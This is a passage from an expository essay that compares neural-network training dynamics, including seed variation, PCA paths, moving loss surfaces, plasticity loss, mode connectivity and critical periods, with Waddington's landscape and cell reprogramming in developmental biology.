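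The Pythia runs were similar in accuracy except for two of the ten at the largest size, which also had spikes in their loss. A researcher who trained only one model of that size would therefore have had a one-in-five chance of getting an unusual run.

The models' individual answers varied more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on two sets of science questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If each question has four equally popular answers, a kappa of 0.5 means two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time.

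The fall from 0.7 to 0.5 could reflect branching into a few distinct fates, but a simpler explanation is that many questions have uncertain answers that change easily. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, a model's answers had a kappa of only about 0.5 with its own final answers, which is about the same as the kappa between finished models. To find distinct fates, researchers would have to check whether the runs form clusters with consistent differences.

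The choice of coordinates matters here too, because networks can follow a shared path in their predictions but not in their weights, as the image classifiers described earlier did. Hu and colleagues (2023) summarized each checkpoint with statistics such as the weights' average size and spread, rather than comparing weights one by one. They then fitted a hidden Markov model to many runs. The model assumes that a run is always in one of a few hidden states, each with a typical range of statistics and fixed probabilities of moving to the other states. In the resulting maps, some runs passed through "detour" states, which slowed their learning.

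Van der Wal and colleagues used maps built from weight statistics to look for early signs of unstable training. Such maps are useful for comparing runs, but a hidden Markov model can divide even a steady change into separate states. If the average size of the weights rose evenly from 1 to 4, a model with three states would probably divide the run into three stages. A detour is also not a fork in Waddington's sense if all the runs end up computing nearly the same function.

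### Smooth curves from random steps

Researchers often draw a network's path with principal component analysis (PCA). This method finds the direction in which the checkpoints differ most, then the direction perpendicular to it in which they differ most, and so on. A plot of the checkpoints along the first two directions can look like the path of a ball following a curved valley.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, show that purely random movement produces the same kind of plot. In a long random walk with far more dimensions than steps, the share of the variance along component k is

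6/(π²k²)

The first component therefore has about 61% of the variance and the second about 15%, so a flat plot appears to capture 76% of the movement. After t of n steps, the position along component k is proportional to

cos(πkt/n)/k

On the first two components, the walk follows a parabola that starts at (1, 0.5), passes through (0, −0.5) halfway and ends at (−1, 0.5). Plotting the first component against the third gives an S-shaped curve.

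The curve appears because random steps in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between two points on the walk is proportional to the number of steps between them. In a walk of 1,000 steps, each of length 1, the midpoint is about 22.4 from both the start and the end, while the start and end are about 31.6 apart. These three points form a triangle with a right angle at the midpoint. Any other stretch of the walk also has a right angle at its own midpoint, so the apparent turn halfway through the walk does not mark a special moment.

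Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared this theory with ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. They saved its weights at every step for 1,500 steps in the middle of training. The plots strongly resembled those of a random walk, except that the first component had a larger share of the variance, which suggests a steady drift in one direction. Training was not aimless, since the network was learning successfully and reached an accuracy of 71%. But because a random walk can produce similar plots, a smooth curve or a turn in one is not evidence that training followed a valley or entered a new stage.

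In a bowl-shaped loss landscape that is steeper in some directions than others, the flattest directions eventually dominate the plots' first principal components, because the weights can move furthest along them. Moving in flat directions often leaves a network's function unchanged, so the most visible part of the path may matter least to what the network does.

This weakens one part of the evidence for a developmental landscape in language models. Hoogland and colleagues reported turning points in a projection of the network's outputs onto a few dimensions. A researcher would need to compare these points with random walks that have similar step sizes and drift before treating them as landmarks. The team's measurements of degeneracy and behaviour do not depend on the projection.

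Paths shared by separate runs are stronger evidence than a smooth path from one run. Independent random walks would each produce a smooth curve if plotted separately, but in a high-dimensional space they would move in unrelated directions. Random walks therefore would not explain a path shared by many networks in one plot, such as the one Mao and colleagues found.

### Copies from a shared checkpoint

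Repeating a run with a new seed cannot locate a branch, because the two runs differ from the first step. An engineer can instead make many copies of one checkpoint, including the optimiser state, and train each copy on the same data in a different batch order. Researchers have trained copies of partly trained networks in this way to study linear mode connectivity.

To test for a branch, the engineer must run the copies until their behaviour stops changing, then compare their outputs rather than their weights. Suitable inputs include the strings of parentheses that distinguished counting parentheses from checking their nesting.

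If copies from an early checkpoint reach two distinct outcomes while all the copies from a later one reach the same outcome, the original run passed a branch between them. Training copies from the checkpoints in between would narrow down when the branch occurred. A gradual spread of outcomes with no clusters would instead suggest ordinary variation.

The number of copies limits what the test can detect. If both outcomes are equally likely, the chance that ten copies all reach the same one is about 0.2%. But if the rarer outcome has a probability of 5%, a test with ten copies will miss it about 60% of the time. The engineer would need about 60 copies to reduce the chance of missing it below 5%.

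Copies of a checkpoint start with identical weights and optimiser state. If they reach different outcomes, something after the copying must have caused the difference, such as the order of the batches. Sister cells are the nearest equivalent in biology, but they may already differ when they separate, and a biologist cannot measure either one completely without destroying it.

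## Surfaces that change while the system moves

Training many copies of one checkpoint can locate a branch only if every copy descends the same surface. That is a safe assumption while the data, architecture and loss function stay the same. But engineers often change the data partway through training, and the signals in an embryo rarely stay constant for long, so the surface changes while the system is still descending it.

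### Cells on moving ground

Cells in an embryo reshape the surface under one another by exchanging signals, which is why Sáez and colleagues describe development as self-organizing. The surface can also shift under single-celled organisms. *From static definitions to dynamic landscapes* (Hernández-Valenciano, García-Rubio and colleagues, 2026) sketches a landscape for yeast in industrial cultures. This landscape has no overall downward direction, because a yeast cell can move back and forth between states as its conditions change.

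In *Classification of transient behaviours in a time-dependent toggle switch model*, Verd, Crombach and Jaeger simulated a moving surface with two genes, X and Y, that repress each other and activate themselves. The amount x of X's product changes at the rate

dx/dt = α + x⁴/(a⁴ + x⁴) + b⁴/(b⁴ + y⁴) − λx

and the amount y of Y's product follows an equation of the same form with its own parameters. Here α is activation by outside signals. The next term is self-activation, which becomes strong once x passes the threshold a. The third is production that falls away once y passes the threshold b, and the last is decay. Depending on the parameters, the two genes have one, two or three attractors.

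The team gradually changed some of the parameters during each simulation. At each short step, they held the surface fixed, moved the cell, and then calculated a new surface. They found four ways a changing surface can affect a cell.

| Behaviour | What changes | What happens to the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Transition | The self-activation thresholds rise | Its attractor disappears in a fold, and it moves to one with little of either product |
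| Pursuit | Outside activation rises or falls | Its attractor moves, and it follows without changing basin |
| Capture after a bifurcation | The self-activation thresholds rise | A new attractor appears, and the edge of the new basin moves past the cell |
| Capture without a bifurcation | The threshold for repressing one gene changes | An existing separatrix moves past the cell |

In the simulated transition, the cell starts at rest, but its attractor moves too fast for the cell to keep up and then disappears. In a pursuit, falling activation can bring the attractor back past a cell that is still approaching it. The cell turns back, so the amount of one gene product rises and then falls. Verd and colleagues suggest this could explain pulses of activity in some genes that divide the early fruit fly embryo into regions.

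Captures, in which a moving ridge overtakes a cell, have no equivalent on a fixed surface, where a cell without noise can never cross a separatrix. Suppose the ridge moves at speed v and the cell is a distance d ahead of it. The slope near the ridge carries the cell away at speed kd, where k measures the curvature of the ridge, so the gap changes at the rate kd − v. The cell escapes if d is greater than v/k, but if d is smaller, the ridge passes under the cell, which then rolls down the other side. In one simulated capture, the cell's path crosses itself, which cannot happen under a fixed rule of motion because each state would have only one direction to move in.

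The team did not fit this model to an embryo, and they warn that larger networks may behave differently. But even this simple model shows that predicting a cell's fate from a drawing of the basins at one moment can give the wrong answer.

### How far the weights fall behind

For a network, let L(θ, t) be the training loss at the weights θ and the time t. Under gradient flow, the loss changes at the rate

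dL/dt = ∂L/∂t − |∇L|²

The first term is the effect of the changing data and the second is the effect of learning. If the first is larger, the loss rises even though the weights always move downhill.

The simplest moving surface is a valley that keeps its shape and travels at a constant speed v:

L(θ, t) = ½k(θ − vt)²

The weight moves towards the minimum at a speed of k times its distance from it. If it starts at the minimum, it falls behind until its speed matches the minimum's speed v, at a distance of v/k. It then follows the minimum at that distance, and the loss stays at v²/(2k) because learning lowers it at the rate v² while the changing data raise it at the same rate.

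In ordinary gradient descent the lag is v/(ηk), where η is the learning rate and v is now the distance the minimum moves per step. If the minimum moves by 0.001 per step and η is 0.1, the weight lags by 0.01 in a direction with k = 1, which adds 0.00005 to the loss. In a direction with k = 0.001, the lag grows towards 10 over tens of thousands of steps and eventually adds 0.05 to the loss.

For a steady drift like this, a fixed surface is a fair approximation only when the data change slowly enough relative to learning that the lag is small compared with the width of the valley. This condition can hold in a network's steep directions but not in its flat ones. With random batches, by contrast, the surface varies from batch to batch around an average that stays fixed.

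### Data on a schedule

Engineers plan some changes to the training data in advance. A curriculum presents examples in a chosen order, often from easy to hard. A mixture schedule changes the shares of different kinds of data, such as web text and code. In both cases, the engineer can work out the loss function for any step before training begins.

In the earlier one-weight network with two disagreeing examples, raising the first example's share from 0.5 to 0.8 moves the valley floor from 0.2 to 0.5. If a schedule raises the share steadily during training, the floor speeds up and the walls become less steep. The weight therefore tends towards a lag behind the floor that is nearly four times as large at the end of the schedule as at the start.

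Once the shares stop changing, the weight settles at 0.5, the same value it would have reached if the share had been 0.8 from the start. If the final surface has a single valley, the schedule affects only how long training takes. If it has several, the schedule can also determine which one the network ends in, much as the length of a signal can determine a cell's fate.

### Replacing the task

In continual learning, an engineer trains a network on one task and then switches to another, often many times. The network may get worse at old tasks (catastrophic forgetting) and may also get worse at learning new ones (loss of plasticity).

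*Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) attributes forgetting partly to conflicting gradients, where a step that lowers the loss on the new task raises it on the old one. It also attributes forgetting to a drift in the network's last layers, where the boundaries between old classes move towards the new classes.

A network can forget even when one setting of the weights would suit both tasks. Suppose the old task's loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² and the new task's loss is ½w₁². Training on the old task from (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5). Training on the new task then moves w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 0.5, which raises the old loss from 0 to 0.125. Both losses are zero at (0, 1), but the old task no longer contributes a slope that would move the weights there. Gradient descent would reach (0, 1) if the engineer kept some old examples in the data.

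In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested the other problem with a long series of image tasks. In each task, a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 images. The tasks did not get harder. The networks classified up to 88% of new images correctly in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, and at some learning rates they did worse.

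In a second experiment, the team gave a network five new image classes at a time and kept the old classes in the data, so forgetting had little effect on the results. At first the network did better than one trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to do worse, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

Many of the networks' units had stopped responding to almost any input. If a ReLU unit multiplies its input by −1 and all inputs are positive, its output is always zero. The slope of the loss along its weights is then also zero, whatever the targets are. A task with new targets changes the surface in other directions but leaves it flat along these weights, so gradient descent cannot bring the unit back into use.

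The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, gives the least-used units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. Resetting a unit that contributed nothing leaves the loss unchanged, but the unit can now respond to some inputs and the surface around it is no longer flat. In the second experiment, the method replaced about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 steps and eliminated the loss of plasticity.

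Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting plasticity requires a random component in addition to gradient descent, but their own results make this seem too strong. In the first experiment, an ordinary penalty on large weights kept the network improving for at least 5,000 tasks, and that method is still gradient descent on the loss plus the penalty.

### What causes the loss of plasticity

According to *AltNet* (2025), the precise cause of plasticity loss is still unknown. Two proposals relate it to how the weights move over the loss surface. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) cites strong evidence that plasticity falls along with the stable rank of part of the Hessian, a rough count of the directions with substantial curvature. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) points to the effective learning rate, the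 step size relative to the size of the weights. It reports that keeping this rate from falling too far reduces the problem, and that raising it again can restore many of the conditions under which networks learn new features. In the moving valley, the lag v/(ηk) grows as η shrinks, which suggests one reason step size matters.

In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) suspected that earlier experiments had exaggerated the loss of plasticity by switching tasks abruptly. They made the switches gradual, for example by training on a mixture in which the new task slowly replaced the old. Across four sets of image and text tasks, gradual changes substantially reduced the loss of plasticity.

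They explain this with a proof that gradient descent stays in the same basin if the surface changes little at each stage. Suppose a basin has a radius of 1 and its minimum lies 10 units from the origin. If the weights are within about 0.48 of the minimum, the proof allows the minimum to move by up to about 0.48 before the next round of training. But the proof assumes that each new surface is the old one with its coordinates slightly stretched or rotated. A new task can also remove a valley or raise its floor, which the proof doesn't cover, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

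Networks can also lose plasticity without abrupt changes. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models with 5 to 314 million weights, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. They trained the models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

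The two smallest models became slower at learning Vietnamese after the first cycle. The model with 83 million weights became slower only after the seventh, when it had trained on 280 billion tokens. The largest model at first improved by more than 1.5%. Larger models kept their plasticity longer, but the delay grew more slowly than the number of weights. The team also found plasticity loss when the mixture of languages stayed constant.

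If a network can lose plasticity while the data distribution stays the same, a moving surface cannot be the whole cause, and part of the problem must lie in where the weights have ended up. Resetting the weights to random values is not always a good remedy, though. *FIRE* (2026) reports that when a language model continued training on new data, resetting all its weights did not beat continuing from the old ones, even though the old model had already lost some plasticity.

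### Changing data in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network acts in an environment and learns from rewards. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, and its expected return is the average total reward that the policy earns. As the policy improves, the network reaches new situations, so its training data change. The objective stays the same, however, because in a fixed environment the expected return is a fixed function of the policy's weights.

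Suppose a policy chooses between action A, which earns 1, and action B, which earns 0.5. It chooses A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so its expected return is 0.5 + 0.5p. At θ = 0, half of the data come from action A. At θ = 3, about 95% do. The data change only because the weight θ changes, while the surface, which is expected return as a function of θ, stays the same.

Many methods descend this surface indirectly, with the help of a second network trained to estimate the value of each state, meaning the reward that will follow from it. *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Igl, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) lists three things that change during such training even in a fixed environment: the states the policy visits, the true values of those states under the current policy, and the targets the value network learns from.

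In bootstrapping, the targets change because they include the network's own estimates. Suppose a single state repeats forever, earning a reward of 1 each time, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. The target for the estimate V is then 1 + 0.9V. When V is 0 the target is 1, and when V is 5 it is 5.5. Each update holds the target fixed, but raising V also raises the next target, until the two meet at 10.

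With only one estimate, a fixed valley centred on 10 would produce the same motion. That is no longer true if one state leads to a second, which then earns 1 and ends the episode. In a suitable unit of time, the two estimates change at the rates

dV₁/dt = 0.9V₂ − V₁ and dV₂/dt = 1 − V₂

The effect of V₂ on the rate of V₁ is 0.9, while the effect of V₁ on the rate of V₂ is zero. Because these effects differ, no potential exists, as with most pairs of genes. The estimates still settle at the right values, but not by moving downhill on any single surface.

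To train a language model from human preferences, engineers often use a separate network, called a reward model, that predicts how people would rate an answer. The language model's loss surface stays fixed until they retrain the reward model, and then it changes all at once. If the new ratings are for the language model's latest answers, the new surface depends on the path that model's weights have taken, so nobody can draw it in advance.

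A policy may also learn alongside other networks. Suppose one network adjusts its weight θ to minimize θφ, while an opponent adjusts its weight φ to minimize −θφ. Then θ changes at the rate −φ and φ at the rate θ, so the point (θ, φ) moves round a circle forever. Each network moves downhill on its own surface, but its opponent keeps tilting that surface. Cells that signal to their neighbours similarly reshape one another's landscapes, although embryos usually reach a stable arrangement.

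Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant to walk using PPO, a common method. When they changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, the ant performed worse after each change. When they kept the friction constant, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. With constant friction, the expected return was a fixed function of the policy's weights, so a moving objective cannot explain the collapse. The data and the value targets did change, and either may have contributed.

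### Early data with lasting effects

Early data can affect a network long after the surface has stopped moving. Igl and colleagues showed this using an image classifier, which they chose because its data was easier to control than a policy's. They altered the training data for the first 1,000 passes, gradually removing the alteration, and then trained on the full, correct dataset for another 1,500.

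| Alteration in the first 1,000 passes | Final training error | Final error on new images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Wrong labels, redrawn on every pass | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels that stayed the same until corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| A small part of the dataset, growing steadily | 0.18% | 23.4% |

All the networks finished on the same surface with nearly the same training error, but they computed different functions. The result in the last row is the most surprising because those networks had never trained on a wrong label.

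The researchers suggest that a network keeps features it learned earlier if they are useful for the new data, even when better ones exist. When they varied how useful the early features were, features that allowed only about 30% accuracy on the final task did little harm, but features that allowed about 60% led to clearly worse results. This supports their explanation. If dormant units were the main cause here, the least useful early training should have done at least as much damage.

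They then trained fresh networks to copy the damaged networks' answers on the training images. The fresh networks did as well on new images as networks trained on correct data throughout. So the damaged networks' answers were good enough to learn from, and the problem was how those networks had come to produce them. They applied the same idea to reinforcement learning by repeatedly replacing the policy with a fresh network trained to imitate it, which improved performance on unseen game levels.

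Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues produced a more extreme case in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points and updated its networks 100,000 times on those points alone. They then trained it normally, but it had still not recovered after almost a million new data points.

In another test, they gave the data collected by a failing robot to freshly initialized networks, which learned quickly. The data were good enough, but the robot's weights were in a poor place to learn from them. Periodically resetting some or all of the weights, while keeping the collected data, raised a typical score on Atari games from 0.380 to 0.478. Researchers have since looked for more specific causes than early overfitting. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, lists inactive units, growing weights and less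 varied network features.

### Time as another coordinate

Arguably, a surface seems to move only because the description of the system is incomplete. If we add time to the state, the rule of motion stays fixed. For the moving valley, the state becomes (θ, t), with rates of change −k(θ − vt) and 1. This also explains why the path in the toggle switch crosses itself. The cell passes the same point at two times, so the path does not cross itself in the enlarged state space.

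However, a system with a fixed rule does not always have a fixed landscape. Time always advances, so the enlarged system has no rest points and no hollow in which training could end. It also has no potential unless v is zero, because the rate of change of θ depends on t, but the rate of change of t does not depend on θ. Treating time as an axis of Waddington's hillside led to the same difficulty.

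The moving valley does have a better solution. Let y = θ − vt be the weight's position relative to the moving minimum. Then

dy/dt = −ky − v

which is downhill motion on the fixed surface ½ky² + vy. Its lowest point is at y = −v/k, the lag calculated above. This works because the valley keeps its shape and moves at a constant speed. It would not work for a valley that disappears, or for a new task with a different arrangement of valleys.

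Adding the environment to the state has similar limits. The two competing networks form a fixed system once the state includes both networks' weights, but that system circulates and has no potential. In continual learning, the environment includes the engineer who chooses the next task and the events that produce new data, and nobody can write down a rule for those.

When the surface moves during training, the main problem is that an engineer can no longer use its valleys at one checkpoint to predict where training will end. On a fixed surface, the basin that contains the weights determines where gradient flow ends. On a moving surface, the engineer can still define a basin as all the starting weights that a particular data schedule takes to a particular outcome. But the same weights can belong to different basins under different schedules, and the engineer generally has to run the schedule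 to find out which.

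## Commitment and reversal in cells and in trained networks

A cell or network is committed to a fate if it keeps that fate under a stated disturbance or change of conditions. Commitment therefore depends on the conditions still to come, just as where a system ends up on a moving surface does. A claim of commitment is incomplete unless it names the disturbance or change.

In the equation from the hysteresis example, dx/dt = μ + x − x³, setting μ = 0 gives valleys at −1 and 1 and a ridge at 0. A cell at 0.3 is heading for the right-hand valley, but a sudden push of −0.5 sends it back over the ridge. A lasting signal of μ = −0.3 also sends it left, because the ridge moves past it to about 0.34. A cell that has already reached 1 stays in that valley under either the push or the signal, but a lasting signal of μ = −0.4 removes the valley. The cell is therefore committed only against pushes and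 signals that are weak enough.

### Old nuclei in new eggs

For a long time, biologists thought that a cell loses or permanently silences some of its genes as it specializes. *Cellular reprogramming for understanding and treating human disease* describes an early test of this idea, which Hans Spemann published in 1938. Spemann tied a hair around a fertilized salamander egg so that the nucleus stayed on one side. After four rounds of division, he let one nucleus slip into the empty side, and that side grew into a second salamander.

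In 1952, Robert Briggs and Thomas King replaced the nuclei of frog eggs with nuclei from other frog cells, a technique called nuclear transfer. Nuclei from early embryos produced normal embryos, but nuclei from later tadpole stages did not. According to *The Transformation Experiment of Frederick Griffith II*, they concluded that development had changed the genome irreversibly.

John Gurdon tried again with a different species of frog, and in 1962 he produced fertile adults from the nuclei of tadpole intestinal cells. According to *Understanding and Modulating Immunity With Cell Reprogramming*, this showed that specialization changes which genes are active, not which genes a cell has. The earlier failures had shown only that the nuclei did not recover under one procedure.

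Gurdon's result also had limits, since nuclei from several types of adult frog cell produced swimming tadpoles but no adult frogs. *The novel tool of cell reprogramming for applications in molecular medicine* suggests that the donor cells may have been less flexible or that the reprogramming may have been incomplete. In 1996, Ian Wilmut and colleagues cloned the first mammal from an adult cell, Dolly the sheep.

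Nuclear transfer is more like lifting the ball to a new place than rolling it uphill. The nucleus keeps its DNA, and with it most of the interaction strengths that shape the surface, but the egg replaces most of the gene products around it. The move is incomplete because the chemical marks on the DNA travel with the nucleus. Even so, in *Deterministic nuclear reprogramming of mammalian nuclei to a totipotency-like state*, immature frog eggs switched on early-embryo genes in mouse nuclei within 24 hours. That experiment measured gene activity, which is a much easier test to pass than growing an animal.

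### Four factors and a low yield

In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka reversed specialization without using an egg cell. They forced fibroblasts, a type of connective-tissue cell, to make four proteins that control genes: Oct3/4, Sox2, Klf4 and c-Myc. Some of the cells became induced pluripotent stem cells, which can again form any tissue of the body.

Few cells make this change. *A ride through the epigenetic landscape* (De Lima Camillo and Quinlan, 2021) gives a typical yield of 0.01–0.1%. By comparison, *Reprogramming barriers and enhancers* reports yields of about 20% for turning one specialized cell directly into a nerve or heart-muscle cell. Better protocols for making stem cells have since succeeded with 90.7% of cells in single-cell experiments. Some reported yields exceed 800% because researchers count colonies per starting cell, and one cell's descendants can form several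 colonies.

A low yield can mean that few cells are able to convert, or that all of them can but rarely do. Suppose every cell has a 1% chance of converting each day. About 10% will have converted after 10 days and 87% after 200. If only a tenth of the cells were able to convert, the total would never pass 10%. Hanna and colleagues reported in 2009 that almost all mouse donor cells eventually gave rise to stem cells if the factors stayed on, which favours the explanation that all cells can convert after a random wait over the explanation that only a few can.

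Rais and colleagues then reported in 2013 that nearly all cells converted within about a week once the protein Mbd3 was depleted. They described the process as deterministic and Mbd3 as a key barrier. In the later paper *MBD3/NuRD Facilitates Induction of Pluripotency in a Context-Dependent Manner*, however, depleting Mbd3 lowered the yield from neural stem cells and epiblast stem cells but not from fibroblasts, so the protein seems to help reprogramming in some cells and hinder it in others.

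Both sides may be describing the same process under different conditions. If a ridge remains between the two states, each cell crosses only when noise carries it over, so the timing is random. If a protocol removes the ridge, nearly all the cells cross at about the same time. A protocol with a yield close to 100% therefore doesn't rule out random timing under the original protocol.

The randomness may also occur mostly at the start of the process. *Lucky iPSCs* describes a study in which researchers filmed mouse fibroblasts for 12 days. Up to 3% of the cells committed early, some by their first division, and all the descendants of such a cell converted 7 to 14 days later. De Lima Camillo and Quinlan similarly describe a random phase followed by an orderly activation of genes.

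### Pushing the ball or reshaping the surface

The four factors used in reprogramming reshape the landscape. The experimenter keeps the cell producing them for days, whatever its own gene network is doing, and this changes the rates at which other gene products rise and fall. The uphill arrow in drawings of reprogramming instead suggests a push, which would change the amounts of gene products once without changing the rule for how those amounts change over time.

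De Lima Camillo and Quinlan draw the central peak turning into a pit that pulls the marble in. *Lucky iPSCs* uses a funnel with the pluripotent state at its lowest point. When the experimenter switches off the reprogramming factors, the landscape returns to its original shape. The cell stays pluripotent only if it has reached a state that its own genes can sustain, just as a signal has to last long enough to carry a cell past the ridge.

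Experiments that stop reprogramming partway fit this account. In one that de Lima Camillo and Quinlan review, researchers switched the factors on in middle-aged human fibroblasts for 10 to 17 days and then off again. The cells lost their usual shape but regained it afterwards. They also kept some youthful features, including an age, estimated from chemical marks on their DNA, about 30 years lower than before. A drawing with one ball and one height can't show a cell returning to its old identity without fully returning to its old state.

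Complete reprogramming can also leave traces. Induced stem cells may keep some of the DNA marks of the tissue they came from, and one analysis found 20 large regions where they remained. These traces may make it easier for the cells to turn back into their original type, although de Lima Camillo and Quinlan add that biologists generally consider the effect insignificant. The two also point out that reprogrammed cells take a different route back. DNA methylation and tightly packed DNA both peak in youth, but the cells don't pass through the same peak in reverse.

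### Copying a network partway through training

Engineers can test a network's commitment much more directly, because they can copy it. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used this procedure:

1. Train an image classifier for k steps and make two copies.
2. Finish training both copies with the same data, but with a different random order and different random alterations of the images.
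3. Calculate the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two finished networks.
4. Subtract the average error of the two networks from the highest error on the line. The result is the height of the barrier.

The team counted a network as stable if the barrier was below 2 percentage points, averaged over nine combinations of starting weights and data orders. When they copied networks before training, the error on the line usually rose to the level of random guessing. Only LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, was stable from the start. For the other networks, the barriers shrank when the team made the copies later in training.

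| Network and images | When the barrier disappears | Share of training completed | Test error then | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% | About 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% | About 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% | About 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% | About 55% | 24% |

The later copies had less time left to separate, which could have produced the same pattern. To check, the team trained some copies for a full-length run regardless of their starting step, and the barriers hardly changed. When ResNet-20 and VGG-16 became stable, they were still closer to their starting weights than to their final ones. The distance between their finished copies was more than half the distance a network moves in a full run.

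These networks are therefore committed early to a region of weight space, but only against one kind of disturbance, a change in the random order and alteration of the data. The region is large enough to contain networks that compute different functions. For the networks trained on digits and on CIFAR-10, Frankle and colleagues counted the images that the two finished copies classified differently. The number was roughly the same whether they had copied the network before or after it became stable.

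The result was different for pruned networks, from which the team had deleted most of the weights. Two copies of a pruned ResNet-20 disagreed on about 1,100 of 10,000 test images when made at the start, but on only about 350 when made after the network became stable. Improved accuracy accounts for only part of this drop, because disagreements also fell from 50% to 21% of the maximum possible at each level of accuracy.

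A barrier between copies made early in training is also weak evidence that they have different fates, because a barrier can separate networks that compute the same function. The test detects commitment in the weights but doesn't show whether the network's behavior is also committed.

### Fine-tuning from shared weights

Engineers often train a network on a large general dataset (pretraining) and then on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning changes the loss surface, which is a larger disturbance than changing the order of the training data, and so a stronger test of commitment.

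In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) pretrained image classifiers on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art or quick sketches. Two copies fine-tuned on the same data generally had no loss barrier on the straight line between their weights, whereas two networks trained on that data from random weights did, even when both started from the same weights.

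The fine-tuned copies also finished closer together in weight space than networks trained from random weights. The distances were 193 and 815 units on photographs, but 200 and 255 on X-rays. The copies made similar mistakes, and their internal features were far more alike than those of the other networks. *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations* (2019) likewise found that fine-tuned weights stayed near the pretrained ones, and closer when the pretraining and fine-tuning datasets were similar.

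Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned copies of a pretrained network stay in one basin. They use the word more strictly than dynamical systems theory does, for a region in which the straight lines between most points also have low loss. Their evidence for a basin in this sense is good, at least for image classifiers. Pretraining determines which region of weight space the copies finish in, and the new data determine where in that region they settle. The region can be determined before pretraining ends. Pretraining beyond the tenth checkpoint added little to final accuracy on sketches, although accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving until about the sixtieth.

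### Critical periods

A shared region is useful if the early data were suitable. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, examined what happens if they were not. They modelled their experiment on cataracts in young animals, which can damage sight permanently if removed too late. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 images blurred by shrinking them from 32 × 32 to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarging them again, then switched to clear images for 160 epochs.

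If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network finished with up to three times the normal error. Blurring the images for 40 epochs did the most damage when the blur began at around epoch 30, and little or no harm when it began late in training.

The network recovered fully from upside-down images and from shuffled labels. Replacing every image with white noise did lasting harm, but less than blur did, probably because a blurred image still contains enough information for the network to learn features that ignore fine detail. Igl and colleagues' experiments with altered early data suggest the same.

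To explain the timing, Achille and colleagues measured the Fisher information, which indicates how strongly small changes to the weights affect the network's outputs. It rose early in training and then fell, and the network's sensitivity to blur rose and fell in a similar way. Blur also made the last layer unusually important. When clear images returned early, the middle layers became dominant again, but after a long period of blur the balance between layers hardly changed.

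The effect appeared in three kinds of network, with a fixed or falling learning rate, and with both Adam and SGD, so it is unlikely that one training recipe caused it. But the experiment allowed 160 epochs of recovery, which is not enough to support the claim that no amount of further training can repair the damage. A different disturbance, such as resetting some layers, might also repair damage that training on clear images did not.

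### Warm starts

Early training can do harm even when all the data are correct. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained networks on half of a dataset until they stopped improving, then on all of it. They compared these warm-started networks with networks trained on the whole dataset from random weights.

| Model (trained with Adam) | Images | Accuracy on new images, fresh start | Accuracy on new images, warm start |
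|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet-18 | SVHN (house numbers) | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Logistic regression | CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 33.3% |

In the team's CIFAR-10 example, ResNets fitted the training images equally well from both kinds of start. Logistic regression showed little harm. Its loss surface has only one valley, so its starting point should matter less. Training ResNet-18 for a few epochs on half the data was enough to cause harm.

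Some learning rates and batch sizes closed the gap, but those runs took about as long as training from scratch. Their final weights also had little correlation with the warm-start weights, so the networks seem to have matched fresh ones by losing what they had learned in the first round.

The experiments used neither random alterations of the images nor a learning-rate schedule, both of which are standard. Frankle and colleagues' smaller ResNet-20 reached 91.7% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training settings. The gap may therefore be a different size in well-tuned training.

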